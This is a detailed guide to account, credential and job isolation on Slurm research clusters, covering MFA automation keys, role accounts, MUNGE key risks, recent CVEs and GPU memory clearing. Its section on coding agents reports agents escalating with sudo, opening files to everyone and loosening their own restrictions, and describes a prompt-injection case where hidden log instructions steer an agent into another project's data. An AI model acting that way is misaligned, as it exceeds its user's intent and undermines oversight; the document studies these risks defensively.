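A script that copies data every night cannot enter a one-time code. NERSC reviews requests for long-term keys for such work. CINECA, Italy's national supercomputing centre, first required a second factor and a temporary certificate only for personal accounts, leaving other account types for later. The University of Manitoba's *Using Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) on Grex* asks researchers who depend on unattended connections to contact the staff instead of enrolling. Until staff find a solution, those researchers' accounts are less protected than the rest.

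Canada's national clusters have a more careful arrangement in which all users need a second factor but can request access to separate automation nodes that do not require one. According to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Automation in the context of multifactor authentication*, applicants must describe which commands they will run. Each key must come from the Alliance's central database, work only from a narrow range of internet addresses, and run only a set command, and it cannot be used to forward an agent. A newer version of the instructions, the University of Alberta's *Automation in the context of multifactor authentication*, also calls for a different key for each use.

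The address limit is the most valuable of these rules, because a thief who copies the key also needs a machine on the right network. The command limit gives less protection than it seems to, because a key that can only transfer files may still be able to replace a startup file in the home directory, which would then run at the user's next login. A key that can only run Slurm commands can submit a job that runs anything. Where possible, a transfer key should be able to write only to one directory that contains no programs or settings.

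### Open sessions

Certificates and second factors control logins, but an intruder who has root on the login node doesn't need to log in as the researcher. Once she has entered her code, the intruder can run commands in her name and use any agent she has forwarded, and so can an intruder whose program runs under her account. At NERSC, where machines accept logins from one another without further authentication, the intruder could go on to the centre's other systems. Her session also stays open after the certificate expires, because the SSH server checks the certificate only at login.

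ControlMaster, an SSH option that lets new sessions use an existing connection, adds to the risk. CERN recommends it so that users don't have to enter a code each time, but malware running as the user on her laptop can then open a session without a code too. If she uses the option on a cluster to connect to another site, an intruder with root on the cluster can do the same. Sharing connections only from a personal computer, and closing them after a short idle period, reduces the risk and keeps most of the convenience.

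On Isambard-AI, all SSH connections pass through jump hosts, where staff outside the Isambard team can block a suspect user and immediately cut her connection. Cutting the connection also cuts off any agent she has forwarded over it, but it does not stop jobs an intruder has already submitted in her name or close sessions the intruder has opened at other sites.

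## Replacing shared accounts and controlling service accounts

Certificates and second factors identify a person only if each account belongs to one person. In many laboratories, several people share one account and its password or key.

Research groups share accounts for practical reasons, and NERSC's *Collaboration Accounts* lists the usual ones. Data stays on disk for months or years, and when the person who created it leaves, Linux permissions often stop colleagues from managing the files. Several people need to change the same software installation. Small teams want any member to be able to manage their long-running jobs. With a shared login, the laboratory also doesn't have to create new accounts every autumn.

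When a group shares one account, an intruder who compromises one member's laptop gets everybody's files, tokens and jobs. If a dataset disappears, the logs give the name of the shared account, and nobody can tell which of its users deleted it, or whether any of them did. When someone leaves, the remaining users need a new password or key, or the former member will still have access. NIST's catalogue of security controls, as Open Security Architecture reproduces it, calls for a process to change shared credentials whenever someone leaves the group.

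As a partial remedy, Clackamas Community College's *IT Security Policy 102b* suggests keeping the shared password in a store that logs each retrieval, which narrows down who could have logged in. Giving each member a separate SSH key for the shared account is better, because the server can log which key opened each session and staff can remove one person by deleting one key. But any member can add another key to the list, and files and jobs still carry the same username whoever created them.

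Some centres ban shared accounts. ALCF (2026), the US Department of Energy's computing facility at Argonne, allows no group accounts. BYU Office of Research Computing's *Acceptable Usage Policy* does not accept the need to share datasets as a reason for sharing an account. Florida State University bans shared accounts except for laboratory accounts that its staff create and its director approves.

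### Personal accounts, groups and named permissions

Personal accounts and a project group are enough for sharing most data and software. The University of Luxembourg's *Collaboration Accounts* directs users to project directories and groups instead of a common login. NERSC, however, finds that groups tend to be troublesome in practice. Groups also don't help manage jobs, but Slurm can let a named coordinator cancel a project's jobs from their own account.

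Some work belongs to a project rather than a person, such as a data feed that must run for ten years. NOAA RDHPCS's *Role Accounts*, from the US weather and ocean agency's research computing programme, describes a good arrangement for such work. Members log in as themselves and switch to the project's account with sudo, which can log who made the switch. Sudo rules can give one member full use of the account and limit another to a single command, such as measuring the size of a directory. The project's leader approves every change. Staff remove a member by taking their name off a list, and nobody else needs a new credential.

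NERSC does something similar over SSH. A project member uses her own password and one-time code to get a short-lived key for the shared account, and the logs link each action to the person who took it.

An intruder who takes over one member's account can still reach everything in the role account. Some NOAA systems require a hardware key to switch to a role account, which is much safer than letting members switch freely. Staff should also keep the role account's list of accepted SSH keys where members can't edit it, so nobody can add a key that bypasses sudo.

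A sudo rule that lets members run a single program as the role account can in effect let them run anything as that account if the program can start other programs, as many can, including text editors and Python. An asterisk in a rule can also match more than its author intended, including a path that leads out of the permitted directory. It is safer to permit a short script that members can't change, with its arguments fixed.

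### When someone leaves

Nath and colleagues found that professors sometimes forget to report when people leave, so every account should have an end date. BYU's accounts last for up to a year before a faculty sponsor has to renew them. If the sponsor's own account expires, the university also suspends logins for everyone they sponsor. The University of Delaware's *Account Audit Portal* describes periodic audits in which each research group must confirm the status of all its accounts. An annual check is only a backup, because a student who leaves a month after it could keep access for another eleven months.

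NERSC ends access in stages when a user's allocation isn't continued. For 14 days the user can log in but not submit jobs, and for the next 60 days they can only access their data. This suits an ordinary departure, but not a dismissal or a suspected intrusion.

The leaver and a successor should use that time to write a handover record. It should list:

- the directories that need a new owner, including any programs that colleagues run from them
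- scheduled tasks and running jobs
- service accounts and tokens that the leaver managed
- shared passwords or keys that the leaver knows, which someone must now change
- SSH keys that the leaver added to other accounts

At NOAA, whoever adds a scheduled task to a role account also adds a comment with their name, the date and an end date, and has error messages sent to their own email address. At BYU, staff usually treat files in group directories as the group's property, so a laboratory that keeps its data there from the start has less to hand over.

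On Linux, SSH keys may still work after an account's password is locked. To close the account, the administrator should also set its expiry date in the past, for example with `usermod --expiredate 1 amina`. Expiry does not affect open sessions and jobs, so the administrator should then end those.

### Accounts that software uses

A service account is a login used by software, such as a monitoring or data-transfer program. It usually has no second factor, and misuse can go unnoticed because no person logs in with it every day. The table gives a reasonable target for each common type.

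| Service | What it should be able to read | Where its credential should work | Need for root | Who renews or removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Load, temperatures and job counts | Only the server that collects the figures | Rarely | Cluster administrators |
| Data transfer | One project's transfer directory | The transfer node | None | Project leader, with an end date |
| Notebook portal | Its own settings; each notebook runs as its user | The scheduler | Only a small part that starts sessions as users | Cluster administrators |
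| Automated testing | One code repository and its test data | A test queue | None | The repository's maintainer |
| Backup | Home directories | The backup server | Power to read all files, but not to change them | Two named storage staff |

Automated testing is the least obvious risk. Anyone who can get a change tested can run code as the service account, so a maintainer should read an outsider's contribution before the cluster runs it.

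A service can have broad power without running as root. *Building the Palmetto API* (Godfrey and Dawson, 2026) describes a web service that lets programs use Clemson University's scheduler. The service first ran as root so that it could act for any user. Before opening it to the campus network, the team moved it to an unprivileged account. But the service still obtains a token for Slurm's own service identity, which it can use to make scheduler requests in any user's name.

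*Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker et al., 2026) describes a small Austrian cluster with the same problem. The cluster denies users access to Docker's main service because that access is equivalent to root on the machine. But one service account uses that access to run the cluster's language models, so the account needs as much protection as root.

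Their public web console is better separated because it holds no cluster credentials. When a group leader asks to add a member or grant SSH access, the console records the request, the approver and a reason. A separate program inside the cluster carries out approved requests. An intruder who took over the console could probably still forge an approval, so that program should accept only a short list of actions.

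#### A backup account that can read every home directory

Suppose a backup server logs in to the storage server every night as root, using a private key with no passphrase. An intruder who copies the key can read every researcher's credentials and change any file. The thief of Fugaku's administrator keys could probably read every researcher's credentials too. If the login and compute nodes accept the same key, the intruder can also log in to them.

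The backup account's read access is hard to reduce because the account has to copy everything. Staff can exclude the usual locations of SSH keys and saved tokens from backups, since users can replace these if they are lost. Without the exclusions, a key that a user deleted from her home directory may survive in old backups for months. They will still miss keys with unusual names.

The backup server doesn't need a login on the cluster if the storage server makes the backups and sends them out. Only the storage server then needs a credential, which should let it add new backups but not delete old ones, so that an intruder on the storage server can't destroy both the original data and the backups. Staff should also encrypt the backups before sending them and keep the decryption key off the backup server, in a place that would survive the loss of the cluster.

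The job doesn't need full root either. Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, and `CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH` lets a program read any file without being able to change it. Since this includes the server's own secrets, the program should have access only to a read-only snapshot of the home directories. Restoring files requires write access, which an intruder could use to plant a startup file, so it is safer to restore from a separate account that staff enable each time. The two people responsible for the backup account should replace its credentials on a set date and delete the account when the centre changes backup systems.

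### Coding agents in a researcher's account

A coding agent normally has its user's files, keys and right to submit jobs, but no account of its own. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) measured agent use on Harvard's main research cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. Users running agents made up 19.5 per cent of observed users and submitted 55.8 per cent of jobs. Because agents and people shared accounts, the researchers had to use the program that started each command to infer whether a person or an agent had issued it.

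They saw agents open files to everyone with `chmod 777`, retry failed commands under sudo and loosen their own restrictions. They also counted 127 exposed API keys in three weeks, but had no comparison figure for people working without agents. Among agent users, 16.3 per cent ran extensions, which bring third-party code or instructions into the user's account.

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) explains why ordinary permissions don't stop a hijacked agent. A researcher asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed, and the log contains hidden instructions to read project B. The researcher belongs to both projects, so every command is permitted. Li reports no attack success rates, but the argument holds for any account that covers several projects. A separate account for each project, as on Isambard-AI, would prevent the agent from reading project B.

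#### What computing centres permit

Most centres with published rules allow AI agents and hold the user responsible. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* treats an agent's commands as if the user had typed them. Harvard FASRC's *AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters* forbids running agents with elevated privileges or using personal AI accounts and API keys for work on the cluster.

Many centres rely on users to approve a coding agent's actions. NSF NCAR's *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US atmospheric research centre, tells users not to let agents run commands without asking. The University of Arizona permits commands that the user has explicitly approved, and its full policy does not count instructions in a prompt as human oversight. But approval is a weak control. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's figure that users approved 93 per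 cent of its coding agent's permission requests. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, but a user who approves requests that often is likely to miss a harmful one.

Other rules concern where an agent runs. Clemson University's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* requires users to start agents inside a Slurm job on a compute node, and Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC* sends them to a separate login server. Both rules keep agents off the main login nodes, but the agents can still open the same files. LUMI lets users run an agent on their own workstation, but treats giving access to an agent on a third party's system as sharing credentials. Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, has the strictest rules, banning any AI tool that sends prompts or data to outside servers, which excludes most commercial agents.

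USC CARC enforces some of its rules in software. Its settings, which users can't loosen in the supported programs, stop an agent from reading private SSH keys and make it ask before submitting a job. A check before each action also blocks destructive commands in another group's directory, even where Linux would allow them, and logs the result. CARC acknowledges that users can install their own copy of an agent. Zheng and colleagues note that a script can often do indirectly what a command filter forbids.

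A container that exposes only one project directory is a firmer boundary, and both Aalto and NERSC suggest one. It doesn't confine jobs that the agent submits, because Slurm starts those outside the container with access to all the user's files. The user should therefore read and submit the job scripts herself.

#### Separate accounts and restricted tokens

*Admin Hardening Options*, one developer's proposal, gives an AI agent its own account. In its example, a user named Alice has an agent that runs as `alice_ai`, which can read the laboratory's shared data but not Alice's private files. Alice belongs to the agent's group, so she can read what it produces. Slurm can limit the agent to, say, two GPUs and ten jobs, and the system's audit log records the agent's actions under its own name. The developer rates the effort as high and has not had the design formally reviewed. The example makes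 the agent's workspace readable by everyone, so an administrator who copies it should remove that permission. If Alice runs a program that the agent wrote, the program runs with her permissions.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific workflows that takes the opposite approach, running every agent under its user's identity with her token. An agent never has more access than its user, and there is no powerful service account to steal. But the platform lets the agent read her whole home directory.

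Restricted tokens fall in between, and Clemson uses them in production. Each token allows only certain kinds of request, such as viewing or managing jobs, and can be limited to certain project accounts when making changes. Staff can revoke a token quickly because the server checks it against a list each time it is used. A restricted token is enough for an agent that only watches jobs. A token that allows job submission is far more powerful because a job can run anything. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that staff can tell them apart in the logs. This works for services that accept such tokens, but the tokens have no effect on Linux file permissions.

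For most groups, a container without credentials is enough for supervised work. A separate account is worth the extra effort when agents run unattended or submit their own jobs.

### What a small group can manage

A laboratory whose administrator is a doctoral student can't run approval queues and token services. Even the small Austrian cluster has the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff. But personal accounts are cheap. SAIAB's *Standard Operating Procedure* (2026), from a South African biodiversity institute, provides scripts for creating accounts one at a time or for a whole course. On an ordinary Linux server, one command creates an account with a project group and an end date:

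`useradd --create-home --groups vision --expiredate 2027-09-30 amina`

The minimum setup for telling users apart is one account and one SSH key per person, with a group for each project. Two people, at least one of them permanent staff, should administer the machine through sudo from their own accounts, and nobody should log in directly as root. Each service gets its own account with a named owner. A spreadsheet is enough to track accounts, owners and end dates if someone checks it every term and whenever a member leaves.

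A laboratory can move out of an existing shared account gradually. The administrator can leave the account's files in place, remove its password and SSH keys, and let named members switch to it with sudo. Existing scripts will mostly keep working because the paths stay the same. The laboratory should also replace every token saved in the account, since former members may have copies.

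## Separating users' jobs under Slurm

Personal accounts keep researchers apart on a compute node only if the scheduler starts each job as the right user and the node stops jobs from interfering with one another. Slurm starts jobs as the right user by default, but preventing interference depends mostly on settings that administrators have to turn on.

### From submission to exit

Suppose a researcher, Amina, runs `sbatch train.sh` on the login node to request one GPU. Slurm's controller, which runs on another machine, must identify who sent the request. It can't rely on a user ID in the message, as a plain NFS server does, because Amina could write a program that sends a different ID.

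Most clusters solve this with MUNGE, an authentication service that runs on every machine. Amina's `sbatch` command requests a credential from MUNGE on the login node. MUNGE gets her user and group numbers from the kernel and seals them with a secret key. The controller's copy of MUNGE has the same key, so it can check the seal and read the numbers. According to SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins*, the key has to be on the controller, the accounting server, every compute node and every machine from which users submit jobs. Only MUNGE's service account should be able to read the key.

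The controller, `slurmctld`, then queues the job and chooses a compute node. Both the controller and the accounting program, `slurmdbd`, should run under a service account, usually named `slurm`. The program on each compute node, `slurmd`, has to run as root because it starts processes as other users. Slurm's administrator guide also explains that the controller signs a credential for each further step of a job, which `slurmd` checks before launching the step. Amina therefore can't get a node to run a step that the controller hasn't approved. But compute nodes accept launch requests from the `slurm` account, so staff should protect it almost as carefully as root.

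Before the job starts, `slurmd` can run a site's preparation script, the prolog, as root. A helper process then switches to Amina's user and group IDs and starts her script, so the kernel applies her ordinary permissions. When the job ends, Slurm kills its remaining processes and runs a clean-up script, the epilog, also as root. Neither script should call a program that users can alter, because a user who altered it could run code as root on every node.

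Slurm can kill only the processes it has kept track of. SchedMD warns in its configuration manual that two of Slurm's tracking methods can lose a process whose parent has exited. An intruder's program could then outlive its job and still be running when the next user's job arrives. SchedMD recommends `proctrack/cgroup`, which uses control groups (cgroups), a kernel feature for tracking a set of processes and limiting the resources they use.

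### What each role can affect

Slurm has its own roles, separate from Linux permissions. SchedMD's *User Permissions* describes two roles that cover the whole cluster, operator and administrator, and a coordinator role for managing a single account. In Slurm, an "account" is a project that the site charges for computing time, not a login.

| Who | What they can affect through Slurm | What the role does not give them |
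|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Their own jobs; by default they can also see everybody else's | Control of other people's jobs |
| Coordinator | One project's members, limits and jobs, which they can cancel, requeue or charge elsewhere | Other projects, or limits above those of the parent project |
| Operator | Every project and user in the accounting database, and reservations of nodes | Full control of the controller |
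| Administrator | Everything the controller manages, including any job or node | Root on Linux, or other users' files |
| Holder of the MUNGE key | Anything, in any user's name | No limit within Slurm |

Some sites have many coordinators. BYU Office of Research Computing's *Slurm Account Coordinator* explains that every faculty member is the coordinator for their own research group's project. An intruder with a professor's login could cancel the group's training runs, but the role would not give access to the students' files. This is a reasonable risk, because staff would otherwise have to handle every stuck job.

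Operators and administrators can also retrieve other users' job scripts, including any tokens saved in them. Support staff who only need to see hidden jobs should be operators at most.

The MUNGE key is far more powerful than any of these roles. Slurm's guide warns that users with root on a workstation that can submit jobs could read the key and run jobs as root on the cluster. Slurm's `DisableRootJobs` setting refuses root's jobs, but someone with the key could still submit jobs as any other user, including an administrator with sudo.

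An intruder who gains root on one compute node can read the key there too. This is one reason root on one node can amount to root on all of them, even if the file server is well protected. Staff can't remove the key from the compute nodes, but they can keep it off machines that users administer. The disk image they use to install new nodes may also contain the key, so it needs the same protection. A workstation that has to submit jobs can instead use Slurm's web tokens, each of which identifies one user to the controller.

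Since version 23.11, Slurm has offered `auth/slurm` as a replacement for MUNGE. It also depends on a key shared across the cluster, so it doesn't solve this problem. From version 24.05, however, staff can add a new key before removing the old one, which lets them replace the key without restarting the whole cluster at once. MUNGE is still the default, and Slurm's guide recommends it.

### Flaws fixed in 2025 and 2026

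Several recent flaws let people exceed the roles in the table. In May 2025, Wickberg's *Slurm versions 24.11.5, 24.05.8, and 23.11.11 are now available* (2025) announced the fix for CVE-2025-43904, which let a coordinator promote a user to administrator. On an unpatched cluster run like BYU's, an attacker with any professor's stolen login could have taken control of the scheduler.

The most serious flaw was in MUNGE. In *CVE-2026-25506*, MUNGE's maintainer, Dunlap (2026), warned on 10 February that a local user could make the service leak key material and then impersonate anyone. On a cluster, everyone with an account is a local user, because they can all log in to a machine that runs MUNGE. The flaw affected every version from 0.5 to 0.5.17. A security audit found it, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited it.

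The same day, Wickberg, who directs Slurm's development at Nvidia, told administrators in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)* (2026) to treat the flaw as one that gives any local user root access. Dunlap recommended generating a new MUNGE key during a maintenance window after the update. Wickberg did not recommend this for sites that updated promptly, because administrators cannot safely change the key while the cluster is running.

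Wickberg's advice was right for the first day. Several administrators replied that they had updated MUNGE on running clusters without harming jobs, so there was no reason to delay the update. However, updating does not invalidate a key that someone has already copied, and the flaw had been in MUNGE for many releases. Replacing the key at the next planned shutdown takes little extra work, and Paul Edmon, an administrator in the thread, intended to do so.

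On 2 September, SchedMD (2026) published fixes for eight more numbered flaws. The one most relevant to separating users was in `sbcast`, which copies a file to a job's nodes. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-65107*, a user could alter the list of groups sent with the file and so write to a path they could not normally reach. On a cluster that separates projects by group, this might have let someone plant a program in another project's directory. Wickberg's *Slurm versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8, and 25.05.9 are now available* describes another flaw that let an operator alter administrators' accounts. Most of the rest could crash Slurm's programs or affected how it handled containers and database queries.

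A site that installs Slurm from its Linux distribution may wait much longer for such fixes. Debian's tracker listed the September flaw as fixed in trixie but not in the older bookworm release, which was still vulnerable. Ubuntu's *USN-8236-1* (2026) delivered fixes in May 2026 for flaws with 2023 CVE numbers. Two weeks earlier, *USN-8197-1* (2026) had fixed one that might let an ordinary user run code as root. A system can have every available update and still be vulnerable, so administrators should check the distribution's security tracker for each Slurm flaw.

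### Hiding jobs and processes

By default, Slurm lets every user see all of its information about everyone's jobs. A job's name or working directory can reveal an unpublished project. An intruder can also use this information to find out which user is running something interesting and on which node.

The `PrivateData` setting hides this information by category. HPC Wiki suggests this starting point:

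`PrivateData=accounts,users,usage,jobs,events`

The line has to be in both `slurm.conf`, which the controller reads, and `slurmdbd.conf`, which covers the accounting database. If it is only in `slurm.conf`, a user may still be able to look up other people's finished jobs. Root, the `slurm` account and operators can see everything regardless.

`PrivateData` does not always hide everything its categories suggest. *PrivateData does not filter the billing info* (Sahu, 2021) reports that one command still displayed billing information on a test cluster with eight categories hidden. The cause may have been the missing second file, since that was the first thing another administrator asked about. Slurm's *Changes in 26.05.0rc1* lists a real bug that let excluded users view or even delete reservations on some clusters. Logging in as an ordinary user and trying the usual commands is a good way to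 check what is still visible. The setting also slightly inconveniences users, who can no longer see whose jobs are ahead of theirs.

Hiding jobs in Slurm does not hide the processes they start. On a typical Linux machine, any user can list everybody's processes with their full command lines, which sometimes contain passwords or tokens. The kernel provides this information through the `/proc` directory. At Lincoln Laboratory, Prout and colleagues mount `/proc` with the option `hidepid=2`, so users can see only their own processes.

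This setting protected the laboratory from a Slurm flaw that nobody there had known about. Slurm can forward X11, the traditional Linux graphics system, so that a program on a compute node opens its windows on the user's own screen. The flaw, CVE-2020-27746, briefly exposed a secret key for that connection on a command line. Another user who listed the node's processes at the right moment could copy the key and perhaps use it to watch the victim's windows or typing. The laboratory still needed Slurm's fix, but its users were not exposed while they waited because the setting hid each user's command lines from the others.

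This is a good reason to have more than one layer of defence, because `hidepid` protects against a whole class of mistakes, not just one flaw in Slurm. `hidepid` does nothing against root or a malicious program running as the same user. Some monitoring software also stops working properly when it can't see other users' processes. The laboratory handles this for its support staff with a tool called `seepid`, which adds approved people to an exempt group for one session.

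### Logging in to compute nodes

Slurm does not stop a user from connecting to a compute node by SSH and running programs there without a job. Some commercial services also allow this by default. CoreWeave, which rents out cloud GPUs, tells customers of its managed Slurm service that any user with an SSH key on the system can log in to any compute node until the customer restricts access.

Two add-on modules can close this route. The older one, `pam_slurm`, refuses a login unless the user has a job on the node, and Lincoln Laboratory uses it. The newer `pam_slurm_adopt` makes the same check, then places the login session inside the job's control group, where the job's limits on memory and devices apply. Slurm ends the session when the job ends. Both modules check only for a job. Salk and Friedrich (2021) point out in *pam_slurm_adopt not working for all users* that the normal SSH login must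 still authenticate the user.

On nodes with several users, `pam_slurm_adopt` is the better choice. Ratnasamy (2026), in *pam_slurm_adopt*, described a cluster that blocked users without jobs but let users with jobs exceed their job's memory limit over SSH and stay connected after the job ended. The first reply asked whether the site was using `pam_slurm_adopt` with control groups. Checking for a job only at login would produce both symptoms.

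The module needs some care to install. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* lists the main requirements:

- `PrologFlags=contain` in `slurm.conf`, in place before any job starts
- the cgroup plugins for both tasks and process tracking
- the module in last place among the account checks for SSH logins
- no `pam_systemd` in the same login configuration, because it conflicts with the module

If a user has several jobs on a node and Slurm can't determine which one a login belongs to, the module assigns the login to the newest job by default. The session may therefore end sooner than the user expects.

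Multi-factor authentication can interfere with adoption. In the mailing-list thread *slurm_pam_adopt module not working*, an administrator traced the problem to the SSH method that prompts for one-time codes. That method runs in a separate child process. Logins by key or ordinary password were not affected. The suggested fix was to turn off the prompting method on compute nodes, which is safe if users have already entered a code on the login node and the compute nodes accept no outside connections.

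An upgrade can also silently remove the protection. Slurm 25.11 broke `pam_slurm_adopt`, and SchedMD's *Slurm Version 25.11.1 is Now Available* (December 2025) announced the repair. After every upgrade, staff should try to log in to a node with a test account that has no job there.

Neither module does much to stop an intruder who has a user's account from reaching a particular node. On a cluster where users share nodes, the intruder can submit small jobs until one runs on the same node as the victim's job. How much the intruder can do from there depends on how well the node separates the two users.

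### Temporary files and GPUs

Staff can give each job its own `/tmp` and `/dev/shm` by turning on Slurm's `job_container/tmpfs` plugin. SSH sessions still use the ordinary shared directories unless staff also turn on the `join_container` option in `pam_slurm_adopt`. The plugin does not cover abstract sockets, which let programs on one machine communicate without a file. Linux applies no file permissions to these sockets, and Prout and colleagues list them among the few openings left on their system.

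Slurm uses an environment variable, `CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES`, to indicate which GPU a job should use, but a program can ignore or change it. Staff can enforce the assignment with a separate setting, `ConstrainDevices=yes` in Slurm's `cgroup.conf`, so that the kernel blocks the job from the node's other GPUs. Without enforcement, Ben's job could run on Amina's GPU and slow her training run, or crash it by filling the GPU's memory. The limit does not apply to a login session that no job has adopted, because that session is outside any job's control group.

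Lincoln Laboratory uses file permissions instead. Each GPU appears on the node as a device file, and when Slurm assigns the GPU, the laboratory changes that file's permissions so that only the user's private group can open it. The restriction also applies to the user's SSH sessions. But it only works if each private group has just one member.

Some sites divide one large GPU among several jobs because a small job can't keep it busy. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature does this in hardware, reserving part of the GPU's memory and processors for each job. This separates users better than running their programs side by side on an undivided GPU.

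#### Data left in GPU memory

Restricting who can open a GPU does not remove the previous user's data from it. Prout and colleagues explain that a GPU does not clear its memory between jobs because it cannot detect that the scheduler has assigned it to someone else. The earlier job's data stays in memory and in the registers, the small stores inside the processor. After a training run, that data could include model weights or personal records from the dataset.

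The laboratory clears each GPU in the epilog, using steps that the manufacturer provides. On a node with several jobs, the script has to clear only the GPUs that belonged to the finished job, and only once all of that job's processes have ended, so clearing also depends on reliable process tracking. If clearing fails, the script should take the node out of service so that Slurm doesn't pass the GPU to the next user. Slurm does this automatically if the epilog runs past a time limit, but there is no limit by default.

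Prout and colleagues do not measure how much a later user could recover, but a site that trains unreleased models or handles patient data has little reason to skip an automatic step.

### Shared nodes, exclusive jobs and one user per node

A site can avoid many of these problems by not letting different users share a node. By default, Slurm's scheduler can place several people's jobs on the same node, which wastes the least capacity. A user can instead request a whole node for one job. Lincoln Laboratory chose a policy in between, in which a node can run several jobs at once as long as they all belong to one user.

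The drawback is easiest to see with small jobs. Suppose each node in a cluster has eight GPUs, and four users submit a total of eight one-GPU jobs. Amina submits four, Ben two, and Chloe and David one each. A single node has enough memory and processor cores for all eight jobs.

| Policy | Nodes occupied | GPUs in use | GPUs idle on those nodes | Who can use the idle GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared nodes | 1 | 8 | 0 | Not applicable |
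| One user per node | 4 | 8 | 24 | Only the user who has the node |
| Exclusive jobs | 8 | 8 | 56 | Only the job that has the node |

With one user per node, the number of idle GPUs depends on how many people have small jobs and how long those jobs run. If Amina had submitted all eight jobs, they would fit on one node and leave no GPU idle. Eight people submitting one job each would occupy eight nodes, as many as with exclusive jobs. If three of Amina's jobs finish within an hour and the fourth runs for two days, seven GPUs then stay idle unless she submits more work.

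An administrator in *Avoiding fragmentation* (2024), a thread on the Slurm mailing list, reported that this policy worked reasonably well at his site. Almost nobody there submitted only one or two small jobs, and most users submitted batches, sometimes of hundreds of jobs, which filled their nodes. A teaching cluster, where thirty students each want one GPU for an afternoon, would waste far more capacity.

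The policy has benefits besides security. If a job tries to use more memory than a shared node has, the node can fail, and every user with jobs on it loses them. With one user per node, only that user's jobs are lost. Byun, Arcand and colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory (2021) also reported, in *Node-Based Job Scheduling for Large Scale Simulations of Short Running Jobs*, that allocating by node made the scheduler up to 100 times faster than other systems. That helps users who launch thousands of short jobs at once, but it still leaves the idle GPUs unused.

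The main security benefit of allowing only one user per node at a time is that an intruder's job can no longer run beside a victim's. If an administrator forgets a setting for `/tmp` or GPU devices, no other user is on the node at that moment to exploit it. An intruder who becomes root finds no other users' processes to read or forwarded SSH agents to misuse. One user per node therefore protects well against other ordinary users, but much less well against an intruder with root, who can still read the MUNGE key and, on plain NFS, everyone's files.

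Lincoln Laboratory kept its other controls when it adopted the policy. Many people still work at the same time on its login, data transfer and interactive debugging nodes.

A site can set `ExclusiveUser=YES` on one partition (a named group of nodes with its own rules) for projects with health records or unreleased weights, and let everyone else share nodes. A laboratory with two GPU servers and ten students can't give each user a whole machine, so it needs process hiding, private temporary directories and device limits more than a large centre does.

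### Notebooks, dashboards and distributed tools

Even if every user has their own node, one user's programs can often connect to another's over the cluster's network. Programs accept these connections on numbered ports, and Linux file permissions do not apply to ports.

Researchers often open ports. Amina might run Jupyter on a compute node so that she can write and run code in a browser. Jupyter requires a secret token by default, but some people turn this off because it is inconvenient. TensorBoard, which displays the progress of a training run, has no login of its own. Tools that spread Python work over several nodes, such as Dask and Ray, start processes that accept tasks from the network and may not check who sent them without extra configuration. Anyone who can connect to such a process, or to a notebook without a token, may be able to run code as Amina. They could then read her keys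 and files without stealing a credential.

A common precaution is to make a program listen only on the address `127.0.0.1`, which other machines can't reach but other users on the same node can. If each compute node has only one user, this is enough to protect a notebook there, and the user can still reach it through an SSH connection to the node. It does not work on a login node, which users share, or for Dask and Ray, whose processes have to communicate between nodes.

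#### How the user-based firewall decides

An ordinary firewall allows or blocks connections by address and port number. That is of little use on a cluster, where an unfamiliar program may open any port and both sides of the connection have legitimate addresses. Lincoln Laboratory wrote a firewall that considers which users own the two programs. It works as follows:

1. A program on one node tries to open a connection to a port on another.
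2. The receiving node holds the new connection and sends the first node a query about who owns the connecting program.
3. It looks up who owns the program listening on the port, and which group that program runs under.
4. It allows the connection if both programs belong to the same user, or if the connecting user is a member of the listening program's group.

After that, traffic flows without further checks, so a long training run doesn't slow down. The laboratory's published version normally covers ports from 1024 upwards, where ordinary users' programs listen.

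If Ben tries to open Amina's notebook, the firewall blocks him because the notebook runs under her private group, which has no other members. If Amina wants her team to see her TensorBoard page, she can start it under the project's group, `vision`, with the standard Linux command `sg`. Ben can then connect only if he belongs to `vision`. At a site that puts all students in one default group, the same rule would let them connect to each other's programs, so the site has to create private groups before it installs the firewall.

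Prout and colleagues report that the laboratory had earlier given its users tools to secure connections in their own code, but few adopted them. The firewall needs no changes to anyone's program, and users can't turn it off. It also prevents two people's programs from accidentally connecting to each other and corrupting their data when both people choose the same port number.

The laboratory's users reach a notebook from a laptop by logging in to a web portal, which forwards their browser to the right compute node. The firewall's rules apply to that connection too, so logging in to the portal does not give Ben access to Amina's notebook. Other centres mostly use Open OnDemand, a free portal, for the same purpose. A portal protects only the connections that pass through it, so without a firewall another user could still connect to the notebook directly from inside the cluster.

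The firewall covers only TCP and UDP, the two usual ways to send data over a network. Many clusters also have InfiniBand, a faster network on which programs can read and write each other's memory directly. Most programs set up InfiniBand connections over TCP, so the firewall can block them, but a program that uses InfiniBand's own connection manager bypasses it. The firewall also relies on the other machine to answer its query correctly. An intruder with root on one node could send a false answer and pose as Amina, so machines that users administer should not be on the same internal network.

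A small department that doesn't want to maintain another custom component on every node can still get much of the benefit for notebooks if staff provide a job script that keeps Jupyter's token on and makes Jupyter listen only on the local address. Some tools, including recent versions of Jupyter, can listen on a socket file instead of a port. If that file is in a directory that only Amina can open, file permissions keep other users out. For Dask and Ray, users should turn on the tools' own encryption or authentication, preferably from a shared template, because few researchers will work out the settings themselves.

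## Running containers without giving users root

Researchers often need software that the cluster's staff haven't installed, such as a particular version of PyTorch with all its libraries. A container lets them bring their own. The risk to other users depends mainly on which user starts the container, because a tool that starts it as root can give one researcher access to everyone else's files.

### What a container isolates

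Linux supports containers through two main kernel features, namespaces and control groups. Namespaces give a set of processes its own view of the system, so a program in a container may see only that container's files and processes. Control groups, which Slurm also uses, limit resource use, but Docker points out that they do not help protect one container's data from another.

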